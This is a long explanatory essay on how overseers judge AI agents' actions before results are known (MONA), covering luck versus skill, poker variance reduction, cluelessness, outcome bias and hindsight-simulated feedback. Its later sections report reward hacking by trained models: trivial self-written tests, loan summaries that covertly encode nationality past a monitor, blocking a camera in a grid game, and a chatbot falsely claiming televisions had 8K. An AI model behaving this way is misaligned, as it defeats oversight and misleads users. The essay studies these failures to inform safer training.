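Nobody has measured how much of the error in forecasts of world events is unavoidable. An overseer may not need to know this, because approving the right action only requires ranking the options correctly, which can be much easier than predicting how each one will turn out.

### Splitting the overseer's error

Let $Y$ be the result of an action, such as the profit on a shipment. Let $m$ be the best estimate of $Y$ that anyone could make from all the information available on the day, and $f$ the overseer's own estimate. The overseer's expected squared error is

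$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{left given all available information}} + \underbrace{(m-f)^2}_{\text{the overseer's own error}}$$

The two parts add because the result's departures from $m$ average zero whatever the overseer says. The variance is the same for every overseer and includes the storms of day 12 and day 21, which nobody could foresee with today's data. The squared gap includes the strike ballot that the overseer missed and any bias or noise in the overseer's judgement.

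An overseer who ranks actions by expected value compares only the estimates. The variance spreads the results around $m$ but doesn't change any estimate, so only the squared gap can cause the overseer to rank the wrong action first.

Suppose route A is worth 10 on average and route B 8, in thousands of dollars. Each route's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, independently of the other's, and no available information would narrow that spread. A's result minus B's then averages 2, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50^2 + 50^2} \approx 71$. A perfect judge of expected value always picks A, but A does better than B only about 51% of the time.

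The table compares this judge with two others. One undervalues A by 3, and the other undervalues both routes by 3.

| Judge | Estimates for A and B | Typical error in predicting A | Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 and 8 | 50.00 | A | 10 |
| Undervalues A | 7 and 8 | 50.09 | B | 8 |
| Undervalues both | 7 and 5 | 50.09 | A | 10 |

The judge who undervalues route A predicts its results almost as well as the perfect judge does, but makes the wrong choice every time. The judge who undervalues both routes still chooses correctly, because the errors cancel in the comparison. They no longer cancel if the overseer approves or rejects each proposal against a fixed standard. With a standard of 6, this judge would reject route B, which is worth 8.

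The manufacturer would need about 96 years to detect the wrong choice from results alone. If it sends one shipment by each route every week, the standard error of the average difference after $n$ pairs is $71/\sqrt{n}$, so the expected difference of 2 equals two standard errors only after about 5,000 pairs. An overseer who knows each route's expected value can approve the better one on the first day.

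The ban on using results in approval therefore does little harm when luck mostly determines the results, because the agent would have learned from them very slowly anyway. It does more harm when the overseer is badly wrong. If the routes differed by 40 instead of 2, about 13 pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

### Skill and luck in a single result

The same distinction applies to an agent's whole record of rewards. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who buy lottery tickets. Both choose their favourite numbers and only one wins, though their choices had the same expected value. To separate choice from chance over many steps, they treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player and split the total discounted reward $G$ into three parts:

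$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \left[\, A(s_t, a_t) + \gamma B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

Here $V(s_0)$ is the average return from the starting state. The *advantage* $A$, called skill, is how much the chosen action raises the expected return above the agent's usual level. The term $B$, called luck, is how much the next state raises or lowers the expected return from what it was after the action was chosen.

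If an agent normally picks the two routes equally often, its average return is 9. Choosing route A has an advantage of 1. If that shipment loses 40, the result splits into $9 + 1 - 50$. If the agent chooses B and makes 38, the result splits into $9 - 1 + 30$. Choosing A was the better decision, even though B had a far better result.

In MONA, the overseer gives approval before seeing the result, so the approval excludes luck and is meant to reflect only the action's advantage. Pan and Schölkopf instead estimate both advantage and luck from what happened. This requires the probability of each possible next state, which is usually unknown, so they train a separate model to approximate it.

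### Subtracting luck in poker

In poker the odds of each card are known, so researchers can remove much of the luck from a player's score. Without that correction, luck can obscure even a large difference in skill. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet). Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016).

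Their method adjusts the score for each chance event. Let $u$ be a program's estimate of what the hand is worth after each possible card. The adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}[u] - u(\text{card dealt})$$

Suppose the next card is a heart a quarter of the time, and the program values the hand at 60 chips after a heart and −20 after any other card. The hand's average value is then 0. The evaluator subtracts 60 from the player's result if a heart falls and adds 20 if another card does. These adjustments average zero, since $0.25 \times (-60) + 0.75 \times 20 = 0$, so the player's expected score is unchanged. The actual score varies less from hand to hand because hearts no longer inflate it.

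The adjustments still average zero if the program's values are wrong. For example, if the program valued the hand at 200 after a heart, the evaluator would subtract 165 for a heart and add 55 otherwise, which again averages zero. Wrong values only make the method less effective, and may even add variance.

Statisticians call this technique a *control variate*. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026), if the estimate of luck has a correlation of $\rho$ with the raw result and the evaluator scales it optimally, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times the original. A correlation of 0.95 would cut the variance, and so the number of hands needed, to about a tenth.

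AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adjusts for chance in a program's own choices as well as in the cards. A good poker player varies its play at random, so an evaluator who knows the program's strategy can treat its choices as chance events. The evaluator can also average over all the private cards the program might have held, because the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

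Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The last column, calculated from their standard deviations, gives the number of hands needed for the same precision.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| Adjusting for chance events | 21.29 | 67% |
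| Also averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

They got this result even though their value estimates came from a much simplified version of the game. The technique worked even better for the poker program DeepStack, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). A later program, Pluribus, lost chips overall in its test against five human players at a time, but Kim and Sandholm report that its play was superhuman when measured with AIVAT.

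Kim and Sandholm also show how the method can be abused. The proof that the adjustments average zero assumes that the evaluator chose the values before seeing the hands, but they fitted the values to the Pluribus hands afterwards. One set of values made every player appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other sets made the same player appear to have won or to have lost, each time with overwhelming statistical significance. When they used the method properly and gave less weight to hands with uncertain values, they needed up to 43% fewer hands, at the risk of a small bias.

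### Why the same adjustment hides a missed strike

A tenfold reduction would cut the 5,000 paired shipments to about 500. The manufacturer could use such a score to assess its overseer, but not to reward the agent.

An evaluator can easily adjust for storms. If there is a 3% chance of a storm that costs 30,000 dollars, the evaluator adds 29,100 dollars back to the result after a storm and subtracts 900 dollars otherwise, so the adjustment averages zero.

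To adjust for strikes, the evaluator needs to know how likely they were. If it uses the long-run rate of 2% when the ballot has raised the chance to 40%, its adjustments add an average of $11,400 to the score of each northern booking. The overseer who hadn't heard of the ballot underestimated the northern route's cost by exactly the same amount, so the evaluator would count the overseer's whole error as bad luck.

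AIVAT works even when its values for the cards are wrong, because its probabilities are correct. Outside games, an evaluator usually has to forecast the probabilities, so it can miss the same things the overseer misses.

### When the spread matters

The error split protects the ranking only if expected value is the right basis for ranking, and expected value in dollars often isn't. Suppose the manufacturer goes bankrupt if it loses more than 100 on one shipment, and bankruptcy costs it a further 1,000. Route A, with its standard deviation of 50, has a 1.4% chance of such a loss, which lowers its value from 10 to about −4. If route B's standard deviation is only 5, its risk of such a loss is negligible and its value stays at 8. B is then the better choice, even though nobody could have foreseen which shipment would go wrong.

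More generally, if $U$ measures how much each result matters to the manufacturer, then for moderate spreads

$$\mathbb{E}[U(Y)] \approx U(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,U''(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The curvature $U''$ is negative when a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, so unavoidable variance lowers an action's worth. If both routes have the same variance, it lowers their worth by nearly the same amount, and A usually remains the better choice.

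An overseer can handle this by estimating $U(Y)$ instead of dollars. The error split still holds, but the overseer has to forecast how widely the results scatter as well as their average. Misjudging the scatter is an error of skill, even when the scatter is unavoidable.

Rare disasters make that forecast especially hard. Suppose one route has a 1 in 10,000 chance per voyage of an accident that costs 50,000, again in thousands of dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 5 per voyage, more than the difference between routes A and B. A clean record is weak evidence about such a risk, because after $n$ voyages without an accident, the chance per voyage could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean voyages, that upper limit is 0.3%, or an expected cost of 150 per voyage.

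Nobody can foresee which voyage will have the accident, but somebody with engineering knowledge might estimate the odds much more accurately than one could from the record alone. A large enough loss also ends the bookings before good and bad luck can even out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that steps in MONA be safely smaller than any that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect by itself. They add that this may severely constrain strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

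### Steps that nobody can undo

Unavoidable uncertainty also matters when it will clear up before the manufacturer has to commit. Suppose route A will bring in 60 or −40 with equal probability, which gives the same average of 10 and standard deviation of 50. Nobody can tell today which it will be, but everyone will know in a week. The manufacturer can't change the route after the ship sails.

Booking A now is worth 10 on average. If the manufacturer waits, half the time it can take A and make 60, and half the time it can take B, worth 8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 34, less whatever the delay costs. If A were certain to bring in 10, the manufacturer would gain nothing by waiting.

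Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*, and the OECD describes it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Here it is 24, which is 34 minus the 10 that the manufacturer could expect if it waited without learning anything.

An overseer who compared only the two routes would approve A and miss the best option. To avoid this mistake, the overseer must foresee that news will arrive next week and that a booking made now can't take it into account, but doesn't have to predict what the news will be. Waiting wouldn't help with the storm of day 21, because it forms long after the ship has sailed.

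### Agents that raise the uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the agent has no influence on how uncertain the result is. But an agent can choose plans that are hard to evaluate, for example by routing a shipment through a long chain of subcontractors.

Suppose the agent could propose ten plans of equal value, and the overseer's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The plan with the highest estimate is overvalued by about 4.6 on average, which is enough to beat a plan that is better by 2. If the plans are harder to judge and the standard deviation is 10, the average overvaluation is about 15. An agent that can predict the overseer's estimates could deliberately propose plans that the overseer will overvalue. Training can also lead an agent to propose such plans without intending to, because it reinforces whatever scores highest.

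Burch and colleagues value unbiased scoring in poker partly because it stops players from raising their estimated value by playing to the scoring method. Nothing guarantees that an AI can't raise an overseer's approval in a similar way. The overseer could mark down plans in proportion to how hard they are to judge, but this would also penalise good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

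### Lenman's bandit

Philosophers have debated a larger version of the overseer's problem, in which an act's consequences continue for centuries. In 2000 James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's main example, in which a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim in about 100 BC. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the millions of killings Hitler was responsible for are also consequences of the bandit's mercy.

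Any act that affects who is born has consequences that multiply in this way, and even trivial acts can affect who is born by changing when people meet. Lenman concludes that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the rest of the argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we plainly can tell, consequentialism must be false.

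The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts much of this about actual results. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she argues that we can never justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another, much as route A beats route B only 51% of the time. She denies that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects don't cancel out either, because the typical size of a sum of $n$ independent effects grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

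Unforeseeable effects can still cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which the dictator arises because nobody helped her. If we give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the foreseeable effects decide which action is better. The MIT notes add that the possibility of larger unknown reasons doesn't weaken a reason we know about. Similarly, luck that varies by 50 doesn't reduce route A's advantage of 2.

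Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, it seems to give a probability of one half that the book is red if the options are red and not red, but a much lower one if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves concedes that an unrestricted principle fails, but thinks it clearly holds for stories that mirror each other exactly.

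Another reply, from Shiller, is that if events involve genuine chance, each act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures, and the mix of futures is nearly the same whichever act we choose. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing it after a fair shuffle. Sparing the woman may have made Hitler's own birth possible without making someone like him more likely. This reply depends on physics being truly random, which remains unsettled. *Clues for Consequentialists* instead argues from statistics that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no one can trace the effects of a single act.

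### Unknowns that cancel and evidence that conflicts

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, some reason to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Studies can estimate how many children's lives the nets save, but saving children also affects population size. People have made serious arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we aren't justified in giving them equal weight and ignoring the issue.

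Greaves tentatively suggests that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the overseer has conflicting reports about the ballot and can only narrow the chance of a northern strike to between 10% and 40%. The break-even chance of 22% lies inside that range, so the northern port is better at one end and the southern port at the other. Because neither port is better across the whole range, a lenient rule permits either one and a strict rule permits neither. Greaves also takes seriously the simpler view that the overseer should settle on one probability and act on it.

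Simple cluelessness mostly resembles the intrinsic limit. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, links it to effects that depend on countless small background conditions, and quotes Lenman's remark that some systems are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations". Complex cluelessness typically involves causes that hold up under many different conditions, such as smoking as a cause of cancer. It is closer to a lack of forecaster skill, because better evidence or a better way of weighing it could change how the actions rank. But some conflicts of evidence may be too hard for any living forecaster to resolve, so a better overseer won't always help. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds fails altogether and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

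Friederich gives an exception that matters for oversight. Alice needs to catch a boat and comes to an unmarked fork in the road, with no reason to prefer either road. This is simple cluelessness, because the two roads look exactly alike to her, but anyone with a map could tell her which one leads to the harbour.

If Alice were overseeing an agent, she could reasonably give each road a 50% chance of leading to the boat until the agent asked to take the left one. If the agent had a map, its request would be evidence about where that road goes. That evidence would be a reason to approve only if the agent wanted her to catch the boat.

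## Outcome bias and the case for judging with hindsight

People find it hard to judge an action by its expected value once they know how it turned out. A manager who reviews a booking after the ship has arrived late will probably think worse of the decision to approve it, even if a storm caused the delay. This is *outcome bias*, which means rating a decision by its result when the result was luck and the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. It is a good reason to have overseers judge actions before the results are known. But results can also expose mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice, and some AI researchers want evaluators to see a simulated result before they score an action.

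### Surgeons and gamblers

Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the standard experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 students a list of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

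The students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. They rated it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Readers of a medical story might suspect that the physician knew more than the story mentions, so another experiment used gambles. Forty participants rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. The experimenters told them that a fair roulette wheel decided every gamble, and that the person choosing had no more relevant information than the participants did.

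| Choice | Rating if the gamble won | Rating if it lost |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| A 50% chance of $200 over a sure $100 | 3.0 | −8.9 |

The first gamble is worth $240 on average, but participants rated it as a bad choice when it lost. Across four such pairs, winning added 9.91 points to the rating. Participants also rated a man who chose the sure $200 higher if the gamble he turned down would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

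In the last experiment, the decision-maker who won had made the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a fellow student choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, where a red card won them both $20. In one version, the student draws red from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one, which is a mistake because the red card suggests that the mystery deck is rich in red. In another version, the student draws black and switches, which is sensible. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them again and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

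Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether results should count in judging a decision, and seven said no. All seven still showed the bias, including four who believed they had ignored the results.

Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend the useful rule that bad results tend to come from bad decisions. A patient's death also draws attention to the arguments against operating, though this explained only part of the outcome bias. A few participants treated luck as a personal trait, and one credited a physician with "good luck with his decisions".

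### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses in advance and then repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version of the story. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

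These gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 times the typical spread in ratings (a measure called Cohen's *d*), compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the original students rated both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across the two designs. Neither study had a group that did not learn the result, so neither could show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

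The new participants disagreed with the earlier ones about whether results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. The 44 people who said results should not count still showed the bias (*d* = 0.64).

Some of those who thought results should count may have been reasoning sensibly, if they suspected that the physician knew more about this patient. Baron and Hershey had tested this in another experiment by telling participants that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation, and by excluding the ratings of anyone who thought results should count. The bias was then 2.9 points on the scale from −30 to 30, smaller than in their earlier medical experiment but still statistically significant.

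### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with *hindsight bias*, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand, even when asked what someone who didn't know the outcome would have predicted.

Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a northern strike at 15% and approves the booking, which is correct at any chance below 22%. The dockworkers then strike. A manager who now says that anyone could have seen the strike coming shows hindsight bias. It is outcome bias if the manager agrees that 15% was the right estimate but still marks the overseer down. Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling participants the probabilities, but outside the laboratory the two biases can combine.

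### Goalposts, narrow defeats and oil prices

Nothing is at stake when people rate imaginary surgeons, so economists have looked for outcome bias in judgements that affect money and careers. They need cases where only luck separates success from failure.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the post or crossbar. Of these, 10,679 bounced away and 2,387 went in, they write in The Conversation. They compared scoring and non-scoring shots taken from within 45 cm of each other and found no difference in how well the two groups had performed. But journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) adds that a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result or when the player was not yet established.

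A match rating may partly reward what a player contributed, and a lucky goal still counts toward the score. The extra playing time that scorers received is harder to justify, since they did not play better afterward. *Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) compared narrowly scored goals with narrow misses and found that lucky goals raised ratings more for light-skinned players.

Coaches also judge their own decisions by results. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) found that professional football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. The final version of the study used basketball. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the three researchers, reports that across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after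 a close win. Teams that lose by one point have nearly the same records over the previous five games and the next five as teams that win by one, so a narrow loss gives a coach almost no information.

The same study also looked at opponents' free throws, a purer case of luck because a team can do almost nothing to influence them. They should have no effect on the coach's decisions, but they had a small one. The coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%.

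Executive pay is a less clear case. In *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, Davis and Hausman (2018) studied 78 American oil and gas producers over 24 years. When oil prices raised a company's value by 10%, its executives' pay rose by about 2%, although none of them controls the world price of oil. Pay responded nearly as much to these windfalls as to other changes in company value, according to their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

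This doesn't prove that boards mistook luck for skill. Pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down, and the effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board. Both patterns would also appear if executives had influence over their own pay and used high oil prices as an excuse to raise it. Companies may also need more work from executives when oil is expensive. Davis and Hausman say they can't sharply separate these explanations.

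### When a result is evidence

All of these studies used cases where the result carried little or no information about the decision. In ordinary life the result often carries some, because the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, writing that if a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, it is reasonable to start by suspecting bad decisions.

Suppose half of all overseers check the trade press and half don't. Shipments are late 5% of the time under the careful ones and 15% under the careless ones. If the manager can't observe the checking, one late shipment lowers the chance that an overseer is careful from 50% to

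$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.15} = 25\%$$

An on-time shipment raises the chance only from 50% to 53%. If the manager learns that a storm caused the delay, and storms are equally common under both kinds of overseer, the chance stays at 50%. The outcome also doesn't change the chance if the manager already has a reliable log of what the overseer checked.

Economists study the same question as a *principal-agent problem*, in which an employer wants an employee to take care but can't see whether they do. In the standard model, the cheapest contract that makes care worthwhile sets the pay $w$ for each result $x$ so that

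$$\frac{1}{u'(w)} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{careless})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{careful})}\right]$$

Here $u'$ is the value of one more dollar to the employee, which falls as pay rises, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. The result affects pay only through the ratio in brackets. The ratio is 3 for a late shipment, so pay goes down. It is 0.89 for an on-time shipment, so pay goes up slightly. It is 1 for a delay known to come from a storm, so the bracket is zero.

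Under Bengt Holmström's *informativeness principle*, a result should affect pay only to the extent that it is evidence about the employee's conduct. By that standard, a footballer should earn nothing extra for a goal that goes in off the post, and boards should filter the effect of oil prices out of executives' pay. Filtering also spares employees a risk that they can't control.

The principle justifies paying an employee less after a late shipment even when the employer is confident that the employee took care, because without the difference in pay the employee would have no reason to take care. Such a pay cut is an incentive and doesn't reflect how good the decision was.

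Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If an AI agent had read about the strike ballot but left it out of its explanation, evaluators might still detect the omission from a series of late shipments.

### Training on simulated results

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When the answer is advice, its value depends on what happens after someone follows it, so the evaluator has to predict that. According to the paper, relying on these predictions rewards the model for making people too optimistic.

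Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which television to buy. Let $s$ be the facts about the televisions and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. $U(s,z)$ is how well the purchase serves them. In simplified form, an evaluator who predicts the result and one who sees it are estimating

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

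In the first, the facts come from the customer's beliefs $b(z)$, which the chatbot can inflate, while in the second they come from a separate model of the world, $P$, which doesn't depend on the conversation. The chatbot can then still influence what the customer buys, but not the evaluator's idea of what the purchase is like.

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) has a language model simulate a customer's purchase and its result before an evaluator gives a rating. The experiments used chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each user chose among three options with eight features apiece, which only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the world. A purchase that lacked the feature the user needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price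 was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

In the shopping task, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its users' true score fell to −0.71. It would tell a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it when none did. Training on ratings given after a simulated result brought satisfaction down to 0.41 and the true score up to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the results were simulated by the small chatbot's own model, which was less accurate.

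Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the honest chatbot and the misleading one before they learned the result. An evaluator who saw only the conversation would have had little chance of telling the two apart.

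But the "result" in this task mostly depended on whether the television had 8K resolution. That was fixed before the conversation began, so chance played almost no part. Like the overseer who hadn't heard of the strike ballot, the evaluators were missing a fact, which the simulation revealed. A specification sheet would probably have worked as well, and an overseer could read one without breaking MONA's ban on observed consequences. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that ignorant evaluators train misleading chatbots, but they hardly test what happens when results depend on luck.

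### The reply from MONA's developers

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to the RLHS paper. They regard a chatbot that flatters its user as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. They accept that feedback from results may help with flattery, but argue that it exposes training to multi-step reward hacking, which they consider harder to detect. They point to their own experiment in which hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes, although that experiment did not test RLHS. They would keep feedback based on foresight and use other methods against flattery, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

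Liang and colleagues worry that a single persuasive answer can distort the evaluator's expectations, while Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent can distort the result if it gets to act again. The shopping chatbot can't act again once the customer has paid, so it can't fake the television's resolution. The freight agent, however, can still edit the tracking system three weeks after the booking.

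A simulator can ignore a chatbot's conversation because words don't change a television, but it can't ignore a freight agent's actions, because they help determine what happens to the shipment. If the simulated voyage includes the forwarder's editable system, a forged delivery record can fool the evaluator there too.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the safety of different ways to construct approval, putting the overseer's own predictions near the top and simulated results near the bottom. If the overseer finishes the task in the simulator, the agent may learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack. If the agent finishes it, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, though the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

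### Three remedies

An overseer can write down a verdict, with reasons and probabilities, before anyone knows the result. Approval in MONA works this way by design. The students who repeated their earlier ratings provide indirect evidence that judging beforehand protects against outcome bias, and a written probability makes it harder to claim later that the strike was obvious. Warning people about the bias is not enough, since participants who said results should not count still used them. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing evaluators' attention to the decision-maker's intentions beforehand reduced the bias. But a written record also preserves mistakes, so if the overseer had never heard of the ballot, it will show a confident approval.

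Hiding the result from a later reviewer removes outcome bias, as long as the reviewer can't guess it. If the manufacturer investigates only late shipments, the reviewer can tell that every case ended badly, so the manufacturer would need to choose files at random or mix in on-time shipments. The reviewer also has to rely on the file, which is a weakness if the AI agent wrote it. One solution is to have a second person look for unexpected runs of bad results and reopen those cases, without changing the first reviewer's scores. Using that person's findings to correct the overseer's knowledge is safer than feeding them into the agent's reward, though they may still influence later approvals.

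An evaluator could also judge many simulated results at once. A storm might ruin a good booking in a single simulated voyage, but in 100 voyages about three would meet a storm, which is the right proportion. Liang and colleagues define the value of advice as an average over possible results, but their training approximates that average by sampling many separate cases, and they did not test whether people judge better when they see several results together. When the options are close, telling them apart takes far more results than anyone could inspect. Comparing routes A and B would again take about 5,000 pairs, so the evaluator would have to work from the simulator's averages.

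Averaging over many simulated voyages removes luck but does not correct the simulator's errors or omissions. If the simulator omits the strike ballot, simulating more voyages will only make the evaluator more confident about approving the northern port.

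## What poor foresight does to an agent trained on approval

When an overseer misjudges one booking, the manufacturer loses one shipment. If the overseer's scores also train the agent, the agent learns to repeat the mistake. The harm depends on the kind of error the overseer makes and on how far ahead training lets the agent look on its own. Most of the direct evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested MONA in three small environments that each allowed a multi-step hack.

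### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

In the first environment, a language model solves programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for a program and then writing the program. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The program's score depends mainly on how many of those tests it passes.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a number-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests.

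In the second environment, a model summarises an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

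Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries, but they conveyed it in a disguised form. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score stayed near 0.4 with or without the change.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 16-square grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. In the released results that Heath examined, an ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes. A MONA agent with ideal approval never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

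The overseer's scores were the same under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training let the reward for a later step count towards an earlier one. Although the MONA language models tried the hacks during training, this earned no extra reward for the step that set them up. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that began by hacking every time stopped hacking under MONA.

The developers deliberately kept these environments simple and designed them to make hacking likely. A fourth environment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, gave no clear result because ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

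### From one step to M steps

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are two ends of a scale. In between, the agent maximises its own rewards over the next $M$ steps, and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. With the steps numbered so that $M = 1$ is MONA, the agent at step $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_I(s_j, a_j) \;+\; r_A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

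Under an ordinary discount, the weight of later rewards fades gradually, but here it drops to zero after $M$ steps. When $M$ is above 1, rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect the agent's choice indirectly, because its best current choice depends on its next one, and training shapes that next choice using rewards one step further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but is probably milder than optimising for the distant rewards directly.

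Looking further ahead (a larger $M$) usually makes the agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over two steps leads to worse results later.

### How noise moved the safe range

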